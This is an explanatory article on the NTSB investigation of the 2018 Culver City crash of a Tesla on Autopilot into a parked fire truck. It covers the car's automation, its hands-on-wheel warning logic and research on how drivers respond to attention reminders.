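# The NTSB investigation of the 2018 Culver City Tesla crash into a parked fire truck

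## Autopilot and the agencies that investigate crashes, as of January 2018

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on by its driver hit the back of a fire truck parked across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The driver reported no injuries, and the truck was empty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, still cites it as evidence that drivers stop supervising a car that does most of the steering and braking for them. It did so most recently in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two Ford crashes that killed three people.

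### Level 2 automation

SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the car industry, divides driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Autopilot is a Level 2 system. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road for hazards, notice when the automation fails, and take over. From Level 3 upward, the automation does the monitoring while it is on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, adopted the same boundary between Levels 2 and 3 in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, which it wrote mainly for cars at Level 3 and above.

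SAE describes Level 2 systems as capable of only limited detection of objects and events, so the car will not respond to some hazards. A Level 2 car that heads for an obstacle without slowing may be working as designed. The design then relies on the driver to see the obstacle, realize that the car will not respond, and brake.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), its report on a fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, cited psychological research going back to 1993 showing that people monitor automation poorly and do badly at tasks that consist of waiting for something to go wrong. It also cited evidence that drivers do not fully understand what driver-assistance systems can and cannot do. A driver who steers by hand and looks away for five seconds may drift out of the lane and notice the mistake. With a Level 2 system on, the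 same glance usually does no harm, so nothing discourages the driver from making it a habit.

### What each system does

Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) controls the car's speed. The driver sets a cruising speed and a following gap, which is measured in time. TACC holds the set speed when the lane ahead is clear. When the sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane (the lead vehicle), TACC slows the car to keep the gap, then accelerates back to the set speed once the lead vehicle is gone. TACC can brake at up to 0.5 g, which reduces the car's speed by about 11 mph every second, roughly half of what hard braking on a dry road achieves. If more braking is needed, an alert sounds, and the driver or the separate emergency braking system must provide it.

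Autosteer keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The driver can engage it only after TACC, and it never runs alone. It needs visible lane markings and switches off without them. If the driver turns the wheel hard enough, Autosteer also switches off but TACC stays on, so the car goes on managing its speed while the driver steers. In the owner's manual Tesla restricts Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver who keeps both hands on the wheel. Interstate 405 is a road of that kind, so the Culver City driver was using the system where Tesla meant people to use it. (Tesla's Autopilot suite also includes automatic lane changes, but the NTSB generally uses the name for TACC and Autosteer working together.)

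Forward collision warning alerts the driver but does not brake. It shows a red car on the instrument panel and sounds a chime when the distance to an object ahead and the closing speed leave the driver little time to react. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes, at full force if necessary, when its software calculates that a frontal collision is imminent. Tesla designed it to make crashes less severe as well as to prevent them. According to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019), AEB on the Culver City car worked between 5 and 85 mph. It released the brakes when the hazard was gone, when the driver steered or accelerated, when the car had stopped, or when the car had slowed by 25 mph. Because of this last condition, AEB could not be counted on to stop a car from highway speed, and a car that started at 65 mph could still be moving at 40 mph when the brakes released.

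Tesla sells TACC and Autosteer as convenience features, and forward collision warning and AEB as safety features. The NTSB makes much the same distinction between safety systems, which alert the driver to a hazard or briefly take control, and convenience systems, which take over part of the ordinary work of driving. In the manual, Tesla describes TACC as a comfort and convenience feature that is "not a collision warning or avoidance system", and tells drivers never to depend on it to slow the car adequately. Under those terms, a driver using TACC is still fully responsible for not hitting the traffic ahead.

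Some evidence also suggests that the label is accurate. Research has shown that collision warnings and AEB reduce crashes, but the NTSB could find no comparable benefit from Level 2 systems. It cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, that compared Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 capability to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. The study included no Teslas, so it is evidence about Level 2 systems in general more than about Autopilot.

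The line between safety and convenience features is not clear-cut, though. All four systems use the same camera and radar. On the Williston car, TACC had its own emergency-braking function for objects that the camera could detect but not classify as vehicles. The NTSB's factual report on Culver City first lists TACC and Autosteer among the car's "safety features" and then describes each as a comfort and convenience feature. Owners would have to learn the distinction from the manual, and Board member Christopher Hart wrote in a statement attached to the Williston report that very few owners read it. Hart thought the name "Autopilot" made matters worse, because airline pilots know that they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is flying, whereas a member of the public may think the word means that the car needs no attention.

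### Hardware 1 and the steering wheel

Tesla built the Culver City car in November 2014 with the first generation of Autopilot equipment, known as Hardware 1. (Hardware 2 replaced it on new cars in October 2016.) The Williston car belonged to the same generation, and Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017) describes its sensors in some detail:

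- A single one-megapixel black-and-white camera sits near the rear-view mirror and faces forward.
- A Bosch radar behind the front grille covers a fan-shaped area ahead of the car. It measures distance from the time a pulse takes to return, with a specified range of 525 feet in ideal conditions.
- Twelve ultrasonic sensors in the front and rear bumpers do the same with sound, at short range, mainly for objects that are close by and moving slowly relative to the car.

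A processor from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, identified objects in the camera image and combined them with the radar data. The rest of Autopilot used the result to compute how much to steer, accelerate or brake. This equipment had particular trouble with stationary vehicles, a limitation central to the Culver City crash.

A car's software changed over its life, while its hardware stayed the same. NHTSA's crash investigators found that Tesla built the Williston car in June 2015, the owner bought it in August, and a software update added Autosteer that October (Herrera, 2018, *Special Crash Investigations Program*). The Culver City car was older, so it presumably got Autosteer the same way. It received its last update before the crash wirelessly on 28 December 2017, 25 days earlier. Two Model S cars with identical sensors could therefore respond quite differently to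 an inattentive driver, depending on their software versions.

None of the sensors pointed at the driver. To check that someone was supervising, Autopilot used driver-applied torque, the small turning force that hands exert on the steering wheel. The weight of resting hands is enough to register. If the system detected no torque for a set time, it displayed a visual warning, then sounded chimes, and finally slowed the car to a stop. (The set time varied with speed and traffic, and at low speed it was very long.)

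The NTSB lists Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo models that also relied on steering-wheel torque to monitor the driver. Cadillac's Super Cruise system, on the 2018 CT6, instead used a small infrared camera on the steering column to track the position of the driver's head. Torque is a weak measure of attention because it detects hands, while drivers supervise a car mostly with their eyes. A driver who reads a phone with a hand resting on the wheel passes the test, even though one who watches the road closely with both hands in his lap would fail it.

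### The NTSB and NHTSA

Both agencies investigate crashes, but they have different powers. The NTSB is an independent agency that Congress charged with investigating transportation accidents, determining their probable cause and recommending ways to prevent similar ones. It cannot require anyone to follow its recommendations. Its statement of probable cause may name a driver or a manufacturer, but it does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accidents they cover.

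NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which every new car must meet. It also investigates suspected defects and can seek a recall. It tends to set standards late. Electronic stability control, which reduces skidding, began to appear on new cars in the 1990s, but NHTSA did not require it on all new light vehicles until September 2011. In January 2018 no federal standard required AEB, and NHTSA's 2016 policy contained no performance guidance written specifically for Level 2 systems. Unless NHTSA found a defect, Tesla largely decided how Autopilot behaved and how long it would keep operating with an inattentive driver.

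NHTSA had opened a defect investigation into Autopilot and AEB in June 2016, after the Williston crash, and closed it in January 2017 without identifying any defect in design or performance. The Williston car had hit a truck that was crossing its path, and no manufacturer NHTSA contacted had designed its AEB for that situation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018), published the day after the Culver City crash, recalled NHTSA's finding that the Tesla had avoided a crash in most of the rear-end scenarios the agency tested. The Culver City crash was a rear-end collision, a type of crash the technology was meant to handle.

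The NTSB publishes its conclusions in longer and shorter forms. Its full report on the Williston crash, which the members of the Board formally adopted, has more than 50 pages, with a long analysis, thirteen numbered findings and seven new recommendations. For Culver City the agency chose a Highway Accident Brief, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). Its 14 pages are mostly factual, with two paragraphs of discussion, a one-sentence probable cause and no new recommendations. The brief is dated 19 months after the crash, compared with 16 months for the Williston report. The Williston report supports each part of its probable cause with a finding and analysis. Readers of the brief have to reconstruct some of that reasoning from the facts, or from the interview transcript, phone records and other documents in the public docket.

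The brief could be short partly because the NTSB had made the main argument in September 2017, when it concluded from the Williston driver's pattern of use that he relied too much on Autopilot and poorly understood its limits. It also concluded that steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. In recommendation H-17-42, it asked six manufacturers of Level 2 cars (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert those who are not.

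NHTSA had examined both whether Autopilot's parts worked and how drivers interacted with it, and had found no defect. Eight months later, the NTSB found that the system's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance on it. The two findings can be reconciled, since a product can perform as designed and still make inattention easy, but only NHTSA's investigation could have led to a recall. The manufacturers did not have to follow recommendation H-17-42. By August 2019, the NTSB noted, five of the six had replied with explanations of their systems and what they were doing to keep drivers engaged, but Tesla had not.

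## The crash of 22 January 2018 and the first accounts of it

Four months before the crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla for a better way to sense whether drivers are engaged. At about 8:15 a.m. on Monday, 22 January 2018, a car and a motorcycle collided in the northbound lanes of Interstate 405, near Washington Boulevard in Culver City. A California Highway Patrol car and a fire truck stopped on the southbound side of the concrete barrier that divides the freeway. The patrol car was on the left shoulder, and the truck was a little farther on, diagonally across the carpool lane.

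The truck was Engine 42 of the Culver City Fire Department, a 2006 pumper that weighed 37,100 pounds. Its crew had gotten out to work on the crash across the barrier. The highway patrol wrote in its crash report that the truck was parked that way to protect the firefighters and the equipment on board, according to InsideEVs' *The Four Sides Of A Tesla Autopilot Crash Are Revealed By NTSB*, an article on documents the NTSB released in 2019. Emergency lights flashed on both vehicles. The truck had red and amber lights at its upper rear corners, red lights at its lower rear corners, and red and yellow reflective tape on its rear doors. When NTSB investigators examined the truck two days later, every light worked, including one whose lens the Tesla had crushed.

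The Tesla was traveling in the carpool lane in daylight and heavy traffic, behind a vehicle that the Tesla's driver remembered as a large SUV or a pickup. That vehicle moved right to go around the parked fire truck. The Tesla stayed in the lane, sped up, and at about 8:40 a.m. hit the fire truck's left rear at roughly 31 mph.

The Tesla struck a fire truck more than eight times its weight, mostly with the driver's side of its front end. The hood buckled almost in half and shattered the windshield. The structure behind the hood moved back until the dashboard touched the top of the steering wheel and the brake pedal jammed. The car bent the truck's rear deck upward and scraped about 40 inches of the truck's left side.

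The driver nevertheless reported no injuries. The front and knee air bags had deployed, and burn marks on the seat belt indicate that he was wearing it. The modest speed must have helped too, since a car at 65 mph carries more than four times the energy of one at 31 mph. Nobody was in the truck. The firefighters told the Culver City Observer that the crash had "scared the heck out of them" (*NTSB Sending Investigators*, 2018).

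### The first week

The firefighters' union gave the first public account the same day, in a Twitter message with photographs. The union wrote that a Tesla traveling at 65 mph had hit Engine 42 and that the driver reported the car was on Autopilot. *Tesla Model S on 'Autopilot' Crashes into Fire Engine* (Gray, 2018) reprinted the message in full.

The reported speed was more than double the true figure, as the car had been moving slowly in dense traffic. The error probably came from the driver, who later told the NTSB that he had set the cruise control to 65 mph and believed he was going about that fast. News outlets repeated it all week, so the public first heard that the car had hit the fire truck at full freeway speed. The error matters because speed affected both the timing of Autopilot's warnings and its ability to respond to stopped vehicles.

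Early reports also disagreed about where the truck was. Gray cited battalion chief Ken Powell, who had told the San Jose Mercury News that it stood in the left shoulder and the carpool lane with its lights flashing. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Autopilot Crash with Parked Fire Truck in Los Angeles Under Investigation* (2018), citing the same newspaper, put it in an emergency lane at the side of the highway. Had the truck been there, the Tesla would have had to leave its lane to hit it, which would have suggested a steering failure. The NTSB's photographs and description support Powell's account.

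The highway patrol was more cautious than the union. It said in a news release that the driver claimed to have switched Autopilot on, but that it could not verify this (Krisher and Durbin, 2018, *Federal safety board is investigating Tesla freeway crash*). Tesla would not say whether Autopilot had been working. It said that week that Autopilot is for "a fully attentive driver" and that it had taken steps to teach drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. This statement matched the manual but did not address what had happened in Culver City.

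In some early accounts, the driver admitted fault. The Culver City Observer wrote on 2 February, without naming a source, that he had reported not paying attention. Teslarati's *Tesla Model S firetruck crash in California* repeated a second-hand account from an anonymous Reddit user, who said the driver was a friend of his father. The user said that a pickup too tall to see over had swerved out of the way, and that the driver had minor cuts and bruises and blamed himself, not Tesla. This description of the vehicle ahead fits what the driver told the NTSB, but in that interview he said he had been looking at the road.

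On Tuesday 23 January the NTSB announced that it was sending two investigators to look at "driver and vehicle factors". This was unusual for a crash without injuries. Statter911's *NTSB to investigate fire engine hit by Tesla in California* (2018), a post on a fire-service blog, identified only one other NTSB investigation involving a fire engine, after a fatal collision with a train in Virginia in 1989. The agency was evidently interested in the car's automation. Insurance Journal reported that the inquiry would let the agency's highway division look for wider problems with such systems, but might not lead to a full report and a Board meeting.

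NHTSA also sent a team the same week to "investigate the crash and assess lessons learned", Shepardson reported in *U.S. auto regulator probing Tesla 'Autopilot' crash*. This was a much smaller step than a formal defect investigation, which NHTSA would have had to open before it could demand a recall.

### The driver

The Tesla's driver, a 47-year-old man, was on his daily commute of about 30 miles from his home in Woodland Hills to his job in Los Angeles. He had held a California license since 1997. The highway patrol officers who saw him right after the crash noticed no sign of impairment, and nobody tested him for alcohol or drugs.

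The driver usually took Interstate 405 because California let electric cars with only one occupant use the carpool lane. About halfway through the trip, he joined the freeway near Sherman Oaks, moved into the carpool lane and switched on Autopilot. He told the NTSB that the carpool lane was his favorite place to use Autopilot because cars there seldom change lanes.

The driver had owned the car for about six months. It was the first he had owned that could both steer and control its speed, and he had chosen the Tesla for Autopilot after researching the technology. He bought it used from a private seller, then had it inspected at a Tesla dealership, where a salesman showed him how to use Autopilot. He received the owner's manual but did not read it, so what he knew of Autopilot's limits came from the salesman and his own experience.

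The driver told the NTSB that relying on the car was "a little scary" at first, according to the interview transcript quoted by Claims Journal (2021). He came to find it reliable at following the vehicle ahead, but noticed that it sometimes seemed to have trouble in direct sunlight or when that vehicle changed lanes. By his account, both conditions were present on 22 January, when he was driving into the sun and saw the vehicle ahead move over. Although he described using Autopilot in those conditions that day, he also told investigators that he would be unlikely to use it when driving toward the sun because it did not work well then.

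The Register's *Tesla Autopilot crash driver may have been eating a bagel* (2019) quotes the driver as saying that the system was "named wrong" and was really a very good cruise control with some more advanced technology. According to InsideEVs' account of the transcript, the investigator asked whether the crash had brought him to that view, and he replied that he had always known it. He had reason to present himself as careful, since he was being interviewed after a crash with a lawyer beside him, so this answer should be treated with some caution. Still, the interview gives little reason to think he believed the car could drive itself. It fits better with a driver who knew some of the limits but had stopped acting on them after months in which the system had mostly worked.

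### What was he doing?

Immediately after the crash, the driver told a highway patrol officer that the car's radio had distracted him. He was less sure when the NTSB interviewed him, saying "Maybe I was changing the radio, maybe not." He could have changed the station without reaching for the dashboard, using buttons on the left side of the steering wheel. He said he had been looking ahead, with his hand resting on his knee and touching the bottom of the wheel. He had coffee and a bagel with him. The crash spilled the coffee and smashed the bagel, and he could not say whether he had been holding either.

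The driver also said that the car "didn't ask me to hold the wheel" that day, but its logs record four such requests in the last stretch of Autopilot driving. He remembered cruising at 65 mph, while the logs show 80. People remember the minutes before a crash badly, so these errors don't prove that he lied, but they are a reason not to rely on his memory for anything important.

It is unclear what the driver said about seeing the truck. The NTSB wrote in the factual report that he was unable to see it in time to avoid the crash, but in the brief it wrote that he never saw it, and used this as one sign of his inattention. The second version counts against him more, because a driver who sees an obstacle too late may have been watching the road with a tall vehicle blocking his view.

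The witness, a passenger in a Toyota Prius that had also been in the carpool lane, gave a very different account. He wrote that he and his fiancée noticed the fire truck and were moving right to avoid it when a dark car passed them in the carpool lane. Its driver's head was far forward, and he "appeared to be looking down at a cell phone or other device" in his left hand. His right hand seemed to be touching the steering wheel. The couple feared that he would swerve into them at the last second. Transport Topics' *Tesla Driver Seen Gazing Down Before 2018 Crash on Autopilot* (2019) quotes more of the statement, where the witness later describes the driver as very focused on "his phone", without the earlier qualification.

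The witness had a good reason to be watching and no obvious stake in the outcome, but he saw the driver briefly, from one moving car into another. According to the NTSB's factual report, staff from Tesla's corporate office obtained his written statement, and Tesla stood to benefit from evidence that the driver was distracted. Levin and Beene (2019) wrote in *Tesla's Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash* that the witness told investigators and police what he had seen, so the account may not have reached the NTSB through Tesla alone.

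The NTSB obtained the driver's phone records and found that he was not talking or texting in the minutes before the crash. But the records do not cover handling the phone or using apps, so he could have been reading or scrolling. The records are therefore not enough to determine which of the two men was right.

The accounts are closer than they first appear. In both, the driver had a hand touching the wheel. He said he might have been holding a cup or a bagel, and a passenger glancing across from the next lane might mistake either for a phone. The accounts differ mainly on where he was looking, and the witness seems more credible on this because the car's data show no braking or steering by the driver before the impact. The Prius is also evidence that people approaching in the same lane and the same light could see the truck in time, though they may not have had a large vehicle directly in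 front of them. In its discussion of the crash, the NTSB listed the bagel, the coffee and the radio as possible distractions but not the phone, and it could judge the driver inattentive without deciding what he was holding.

The driver and his lawyer offered another explanation, that no cones or flares had marked the lane closure. InsideEVs noted that the lawyer raised this first and the driver repeated it. The highway patrol was not persuaded and attributed the crash to his driving at an unsafe speed for the traffic conditions. The car was doing 31 mph where the limit was 65, but the charge concerns the speed that conditions allow, and a fire truck was in the lane.

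### What the investigators had to work with

The NTSB examined the Tesla in a Santa Monica tow yard on 25 and 26 January. The car had no event data recorder, a small memory in most modern cars that stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds before a crash. Investigators can usually read these recorders themselves. The damage made it unsafe to power up the central screen from the car's battery. The investigators found nothing wrong with the mechanical parts of the brakes, but could not test the brakes in operation because the pedal was jammed. They did not measure the crushed car, although measurements might have allowed a separate estimate of the impact speed.

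Investigators removed the central computer, the camera and the radar and sent them to Washington for analysis. No data from the camera were available, so the NTSB had no image of the road, the truck or the sun from the car. The missing data also left one of the driver's claims unresolved. He said that Tesla had replaced the camera, he thought twice, and the radar once, after a few days in which Autopilot would not engage. The NTSB reviewed eighteen maintenance records and described them as routine maintenance and miscellaneous warranty repairs. Its brief does not cover the replacements, or whether glare had affected the camera or the driver.

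Its two documents also contradict each other in places:

- **Location.** The factual report has the crash about 1,000 feet south of Washington Boulevard, and the brief has it about 350 feet north. The brief is probably right, since it also describes an exit lane for Washington Boulevard at the spot, and southbound drivers would normally reach the exit before the street.
- **The driver's record.** In the factual report, the NTSB cites an insurance database that lists six earlier crashes, the latest in 2006, without saying who caused them. In the brief it states that he had no history of crashes. Claims at least eleven years old, with no information on fault, reveal little about how he drove in 2018, but the statement in the brief is wrong if the database is right.
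- **Dates.** The factual report calls 22 January a Thursday and dates the driver's interview to that day. InsideEVs found the date 26 January on the transcript, which must be correct, because the NTSB did not announce its investigators' trip until the 23rd.

(An apparent conflict over the motorcycle crash may not be one. The brief has it 25 minutes before the Tesla's, while the factual report has the crews responding at about 8:25, so they may simply have taken ten minutes to respond.)

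These slips do not affect the main events. A more serious limitation is that the detailed record of the drive came from Tesla, which downloaded the car's logs wirelessly and gave them to the NTSB on request. Without an event data recorder, the agency had no standard, independent record to check them against. There are still some grounds for trusting the logs. They match the driver's account that Autopilot was on and that the vehicle ahead changed lanes, and they include facts that Tesla had no reason to invent, such as the car's acceleration toward a parked fire truck. They are the only measure of how long the driver had gone without touching the wheel firmly enough for the car to detect it.

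## The 2018–2019 investigation of the hands-on-wheel warnings

Tesla's logs cover the whole trip, which lasted about 66 minutes. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes and 4 seconds of that, and in this time it detected driver-applied torque for 78 seconds, or about 4.5%. The last stretch of Autopilot driving ran for 13 minutes and 48 seconds without a break and ended in the crash. The system detected torque for 51 seconds of it, about 6%. (That leaves 27 seconds in just over 15 minutes for the earlier driving on Autopilot, or 3%.)

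During the last stretch, the car displayed four alerts telling the driver to put his hands on the wheel and sounded one chime, after the first alert. The NTSB wrote in its factual report that he put his hands on the wheel immediately after each alert. That can't be quite right for the first one, because the chime sounded only after 15 seconds without a response. He responded to the other three before a chime was due. The last alert came about nine minutes into the stretch, and the system stopped detecting torque on the wheel roughly a minute later. It detected none in the remaining 3 minutes and 41 seconds before the car hit the fire truck.

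About five minutes before the crash, around the time of the last alert, the driver also set the cruising speed to 80 mph. So he was still operating the car and responding to its alerts, but he otherwise left the steering to Autosteer.

### When the car gave a warning

The timing of the warnings came from the software version that the car had received in December 2017. Tesla explained the logic to the NTSB. It applied on a divided highway without sharp curves or construction, as long as the system detected no errors and the driver kept off the accelerator:

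1. The system counted the time since it last detected torque on the steering wheel.
2. Above 45 mph, it displayed a visual warning after 3 minutes if there was a lead vehicle and after 2 minutes if there was none. Between 8 and 25 mph, it waited 10 minutes.
3. If it still detected no torque 15 seconds after the visual warning, it sounded a chime.
4. It sounded a second chime 10 seconds after the first.
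5. After 5 more seconds it sounded a third chime and began to slow the car to a complete stop.

Torque at any point canceled the warnings and reset the count, which restarted as soon as the torque stopped. A driver following another car on the highway could therefore avoid every chime by applying detectable torque for one second every three minutes, or about 0.6% of the time. The Culver City driver's 4.5% was several times that minimum, though it looks very low given the manual's instruction to keep hands on the wheel at all times.

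The published rules don't cover speeds between 25 and 45 mph, which may matter for the earlier part of the drive. Four alerts in about nine minutes is too many for a three-minute interval, so some must have come sooner. Either the car had no lead vehicle at those times or another interval applied. The second explanation is quite possible, because the NTSB wrote that the car was following a lead vehicle during most of the Autopilot driving.

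The software allowed the longest hands-off periods at low speed, and at high speed it allowed more time behind a lead vehicle than on an open road. The NTSB does not give Tesla's reasons, but presumably they were that a slow crash does less harm and that a vehicle moving ahead is some evidence that the lane is clear. But a driver close behind a tall vehicle can see less of the road and has less time to react if that vehicle moves aside to reveal an obstacle.

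European rules were stricter. Under a 2017 United Nations regulation, a car had to display a warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and add a sound after 30 seconds, according to *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor et al., 2021). Most American states did not specifically prohibit hands-off driving.

### The last 3 minutes and 41 seconds

Shortly before the crash, the car was moving through heavy traffic at 4 to 24 mph, so the ten-minute interval applied. The car gave no hands-off warning during 221 seconds without torque on the steering wheel because its software was not set to give the next visual warning for another 379 seconds.

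Tesla later shortened this interval. The NTSB noted that by August 2019, the current version of Autopilot gave a warning after two minutes at speeds below 25 mph. The table shows when each step would have come, relative to the crash, if the system had detected no torque throughout. It assumes the newer version kept the same steps after the first warning.

| Step | 10-minute interval (8–25 mph, in force in January 2018) | 3-minute interval (above 45 mph, behind a lead vehicle) | 2-minute interval (below 25 mph, in force by August 2019) |
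|---|---|---|---|
| Visual warning | 6 min 19 s after | 41 s before | 1 min 41 s before |
| First chime | 6 min 34 s after | 26 s before | 1 min 26 s before |
| Second chime | 6 min 44 s after | 16 s before | 1 min 16 s before |
| Third chime, car begins to slow | 6 min 49 s after | 11 s before | 1 min 11 s before |

Under the two-minute rule, the driver would have seen a warning 101 seconds before the crash. Based on his earlier behavior, he would probably have touched the wheel within 15 seconds, restarting the count. The next warning would not have been due until at least 240 seconds after the last recorded torque. The car had hit the truck by then, so he would have received only one warning. Based on the car's speeds, the fire truck was between 600 and 3,600 feet ahead when that warning would have appeared, probably hidden behind other traffic.

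The newer rule would have prevented the crash most reliably if the driver had ignored the warnings, because touching the wheel would have kept the car going. If he had ignored them, the car would have begun slowing more than a minute before the time of the actual crash and stopped in the carpool lane, where another car might have hit it from behind.

In September 2019, Tesla defended the system in a statement to Fortune (2019). It said that it had adjusted the time between warnings, and that Autopilot repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and prevents further use when they ignore the warnings. The Culver City driver did respond to warnings, in one case after a chime, and there is no sign in the logs that he came close to losing access to Autopilot.

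A warning could still have helped by making the driver more watchful for the next couple of minutes, though the research on reminders, discussed below, gives little reason to expect this.

### What the torque sensor detects

The NTSB's factual report states that the driver "had his hands off the wheel" for 12 minutes and 57 seconds of the last stretch. That figure is the length of the stretch minus the 51 seconds of detected torque, so it counts all time without detected torque as time with his hands off the wheel. The brief is more precise in places, describing the same periods as time when the system did not detect driver-applied torque.

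A sensor of this kind measures turning force, not contact, so it can miss a hand that is touching the wheel. A hand hanging from the side of the wheel pulls that side down and turns the wheel slightly. A hand touching the bottom mostly pushes toward or away from the wheel's center, which does not turn it, and if the hand is resting on the driver's knee, the knee carries most of its weight. The driver described this last position, so he may well have been touching the wheel for much of the time logged as hands-off.

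The driver also had a reason to touch the wheel lightly. He told the NTSB that his steering sometimes overrode Autopilot and disengaged it while he was holding the wheel, and that he would then switch it back on. Autosteer needed enough force on the wheel to detect a hand but switched off if the force was too great. The manual's advice to hold the wheel loosely fits this design, but a driver whose grip sometimes turns the system off may learn to hold the wheel too loosely for the sensor to detect.

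For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) filmed 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, that car's Autopilot, like the Culver City car's, relied on steering torque to detect the driver's hands. Among alerts where the video showed the driver's hands, 52% of those that went no further than a visual message began when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. So did eight of the nine that ended with the car slowing down and locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The Culver City car was older and had different warning intervals, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, the results make it hard to conclude that the driver's hands were off the wheel for the whole 3 minutes and 41 seconds in which the car detected no torque.

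The log is therefore compatible with the accounts of both the driver and the witness in the Prius. Both men said the driver had a hand on the wheel, and either could be right without the system detecting any torque. They disagreed about where the driver was looking, which torque readings do not indicate.

The log does show that the driver did not steer with any noticeable force for almost four minutes. The NTSB took this as a sign that he relied too much on the automation. It is fair evidence that he had left the steering to Autosteer, but that is what Autosteer is for, and an attentive driver with a light touch on the wheel could have produced the same record. The lack of any braking or steering after the lead vehicle moved away is better evidence of inattention.

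### Would hands on the wheel have helped?

Pipkorn and colleagues tested a situation very close to the one in Culver City. They used data on 76 drivers from two of the three test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Each participant spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo that appeared to drive itself behind another car at up to 43 mph, though a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. The car ahead then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead in the Volvo's lane. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. In Culver City, the lead vehicle changed lanes three to four seconds before the impact, although the Tesla was traveling more slowly than the Volvo.

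The researchers required 30 of the participants to keep their hands on the wheel, and reminded them if they let go for five seconds. Nine of these drivers (30%) crashed, as did 12 of the 46 (26%) who did not have to hold the wheel. The requirement did not make drivers steer sooner. In a comparison of 30 drivers with the requirement and 30 without it, those with it began steering a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.58 seconds for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

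All but one of the participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, but 21 still crashed. All 21 said afterward that they had trusted the car to handle the situation, although the researchers had told them beforehand that it might not react to objects in the lane. None of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. People gave these ratings after they knew whether they had crashed, so trust may not have caused the difference. Still, the crashes are hard to explain only by where drivers had their hands and eyes. Many of these drivers seem to have seen the object and waited for the car to deal with it.

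The experiment was limited because the drivers knew they were in a study and there was no other traffic on the track. They also glimpsed the object from the top of a hill about 11 seconds before reaching it, an early view the Culver City driver may not have had. But 55 of the 76 avoided it, so three seconds can be enough for most people who are watching the road. The results suggest that one more touch of the wheel would have made little difference for the Tesla driver unless it had also changed what he was looking at and what he expected the car to do.

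### How drivers learn to satisfy reminders

The Model 3 study is the most direct evidence on how reminders affect behavior. The 14 drivers had never used partial automation before and received about 90 minutes of training. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, roughly one every three miles. Of these alerts, 98% ended at the first, silent stage, after three seconds on average. Mueller and colleagues published the final version in a journal in May 2025.

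Over the month, the drivers became better at dealing with the alerts. The rate of escalated alerts fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, but the rate of initial alerts rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Around these initial alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on things unrelated to driving rose by 9. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended. They had learned how long they could do something else before the system made them stop. In about 3% of cases, they responded by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands.

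The result most relevant to the Culver City crash may be that drivers looked at the road about as much after an initial alert as before it. In the ten seconds before the alert, they spent an estimated 77% of the time looking at the road. This fell to 56% during the alert, because they looked at the car's central screen, where the message appeared, and returned to 74% in the ten seconds afterward. If the Culver City driver reacted in the same way, a message 101 seconds before the crash would have had no effect on his attention just before impact.

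This is a small study, and twelve of its participants were men. Video of the eyes was missing or unusable for about a third of the alerts. Nor did the researchers measure what drivers did over whole trips, so the changes near the alerts may not be typical of the rest. And the reminders were not useless: escalated alerts became rarer, and only one of the 16 lockouts happened in the last week. (A single driver was responsible for 12 of them, which is a reason not to make too much of that trend.)

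Drivers behaved similarly in a car from another manufacturer. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, studied 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system, like Autopilot, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The volunteers were in three groups, each with a different version of the software. All three groups ate, groomed or used electronics more often with the system on than with it off, and the first two did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group had updated attention reminders but was distracted more than 30% of the time while using Pilot Assist. Its members also drove a lot on highways, so the comparison between groups doesn't show whether the new reminders helped.

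The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) carried out both studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its president, David Harkey, blamed the training drivers get from such systems. He said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that.

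Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier warnings and faster escalation might leave less time for distraction, but say this needs testing. Under the 15-second European limit, the Culver City driver could have received as many as 14 visual warnings in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. So many interruptions might have made it impractical to do much else. He might also have learned to keep slightly more weight on the wheel, which would have stopped the warnings and left him free to look away from the road.

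### Cameras

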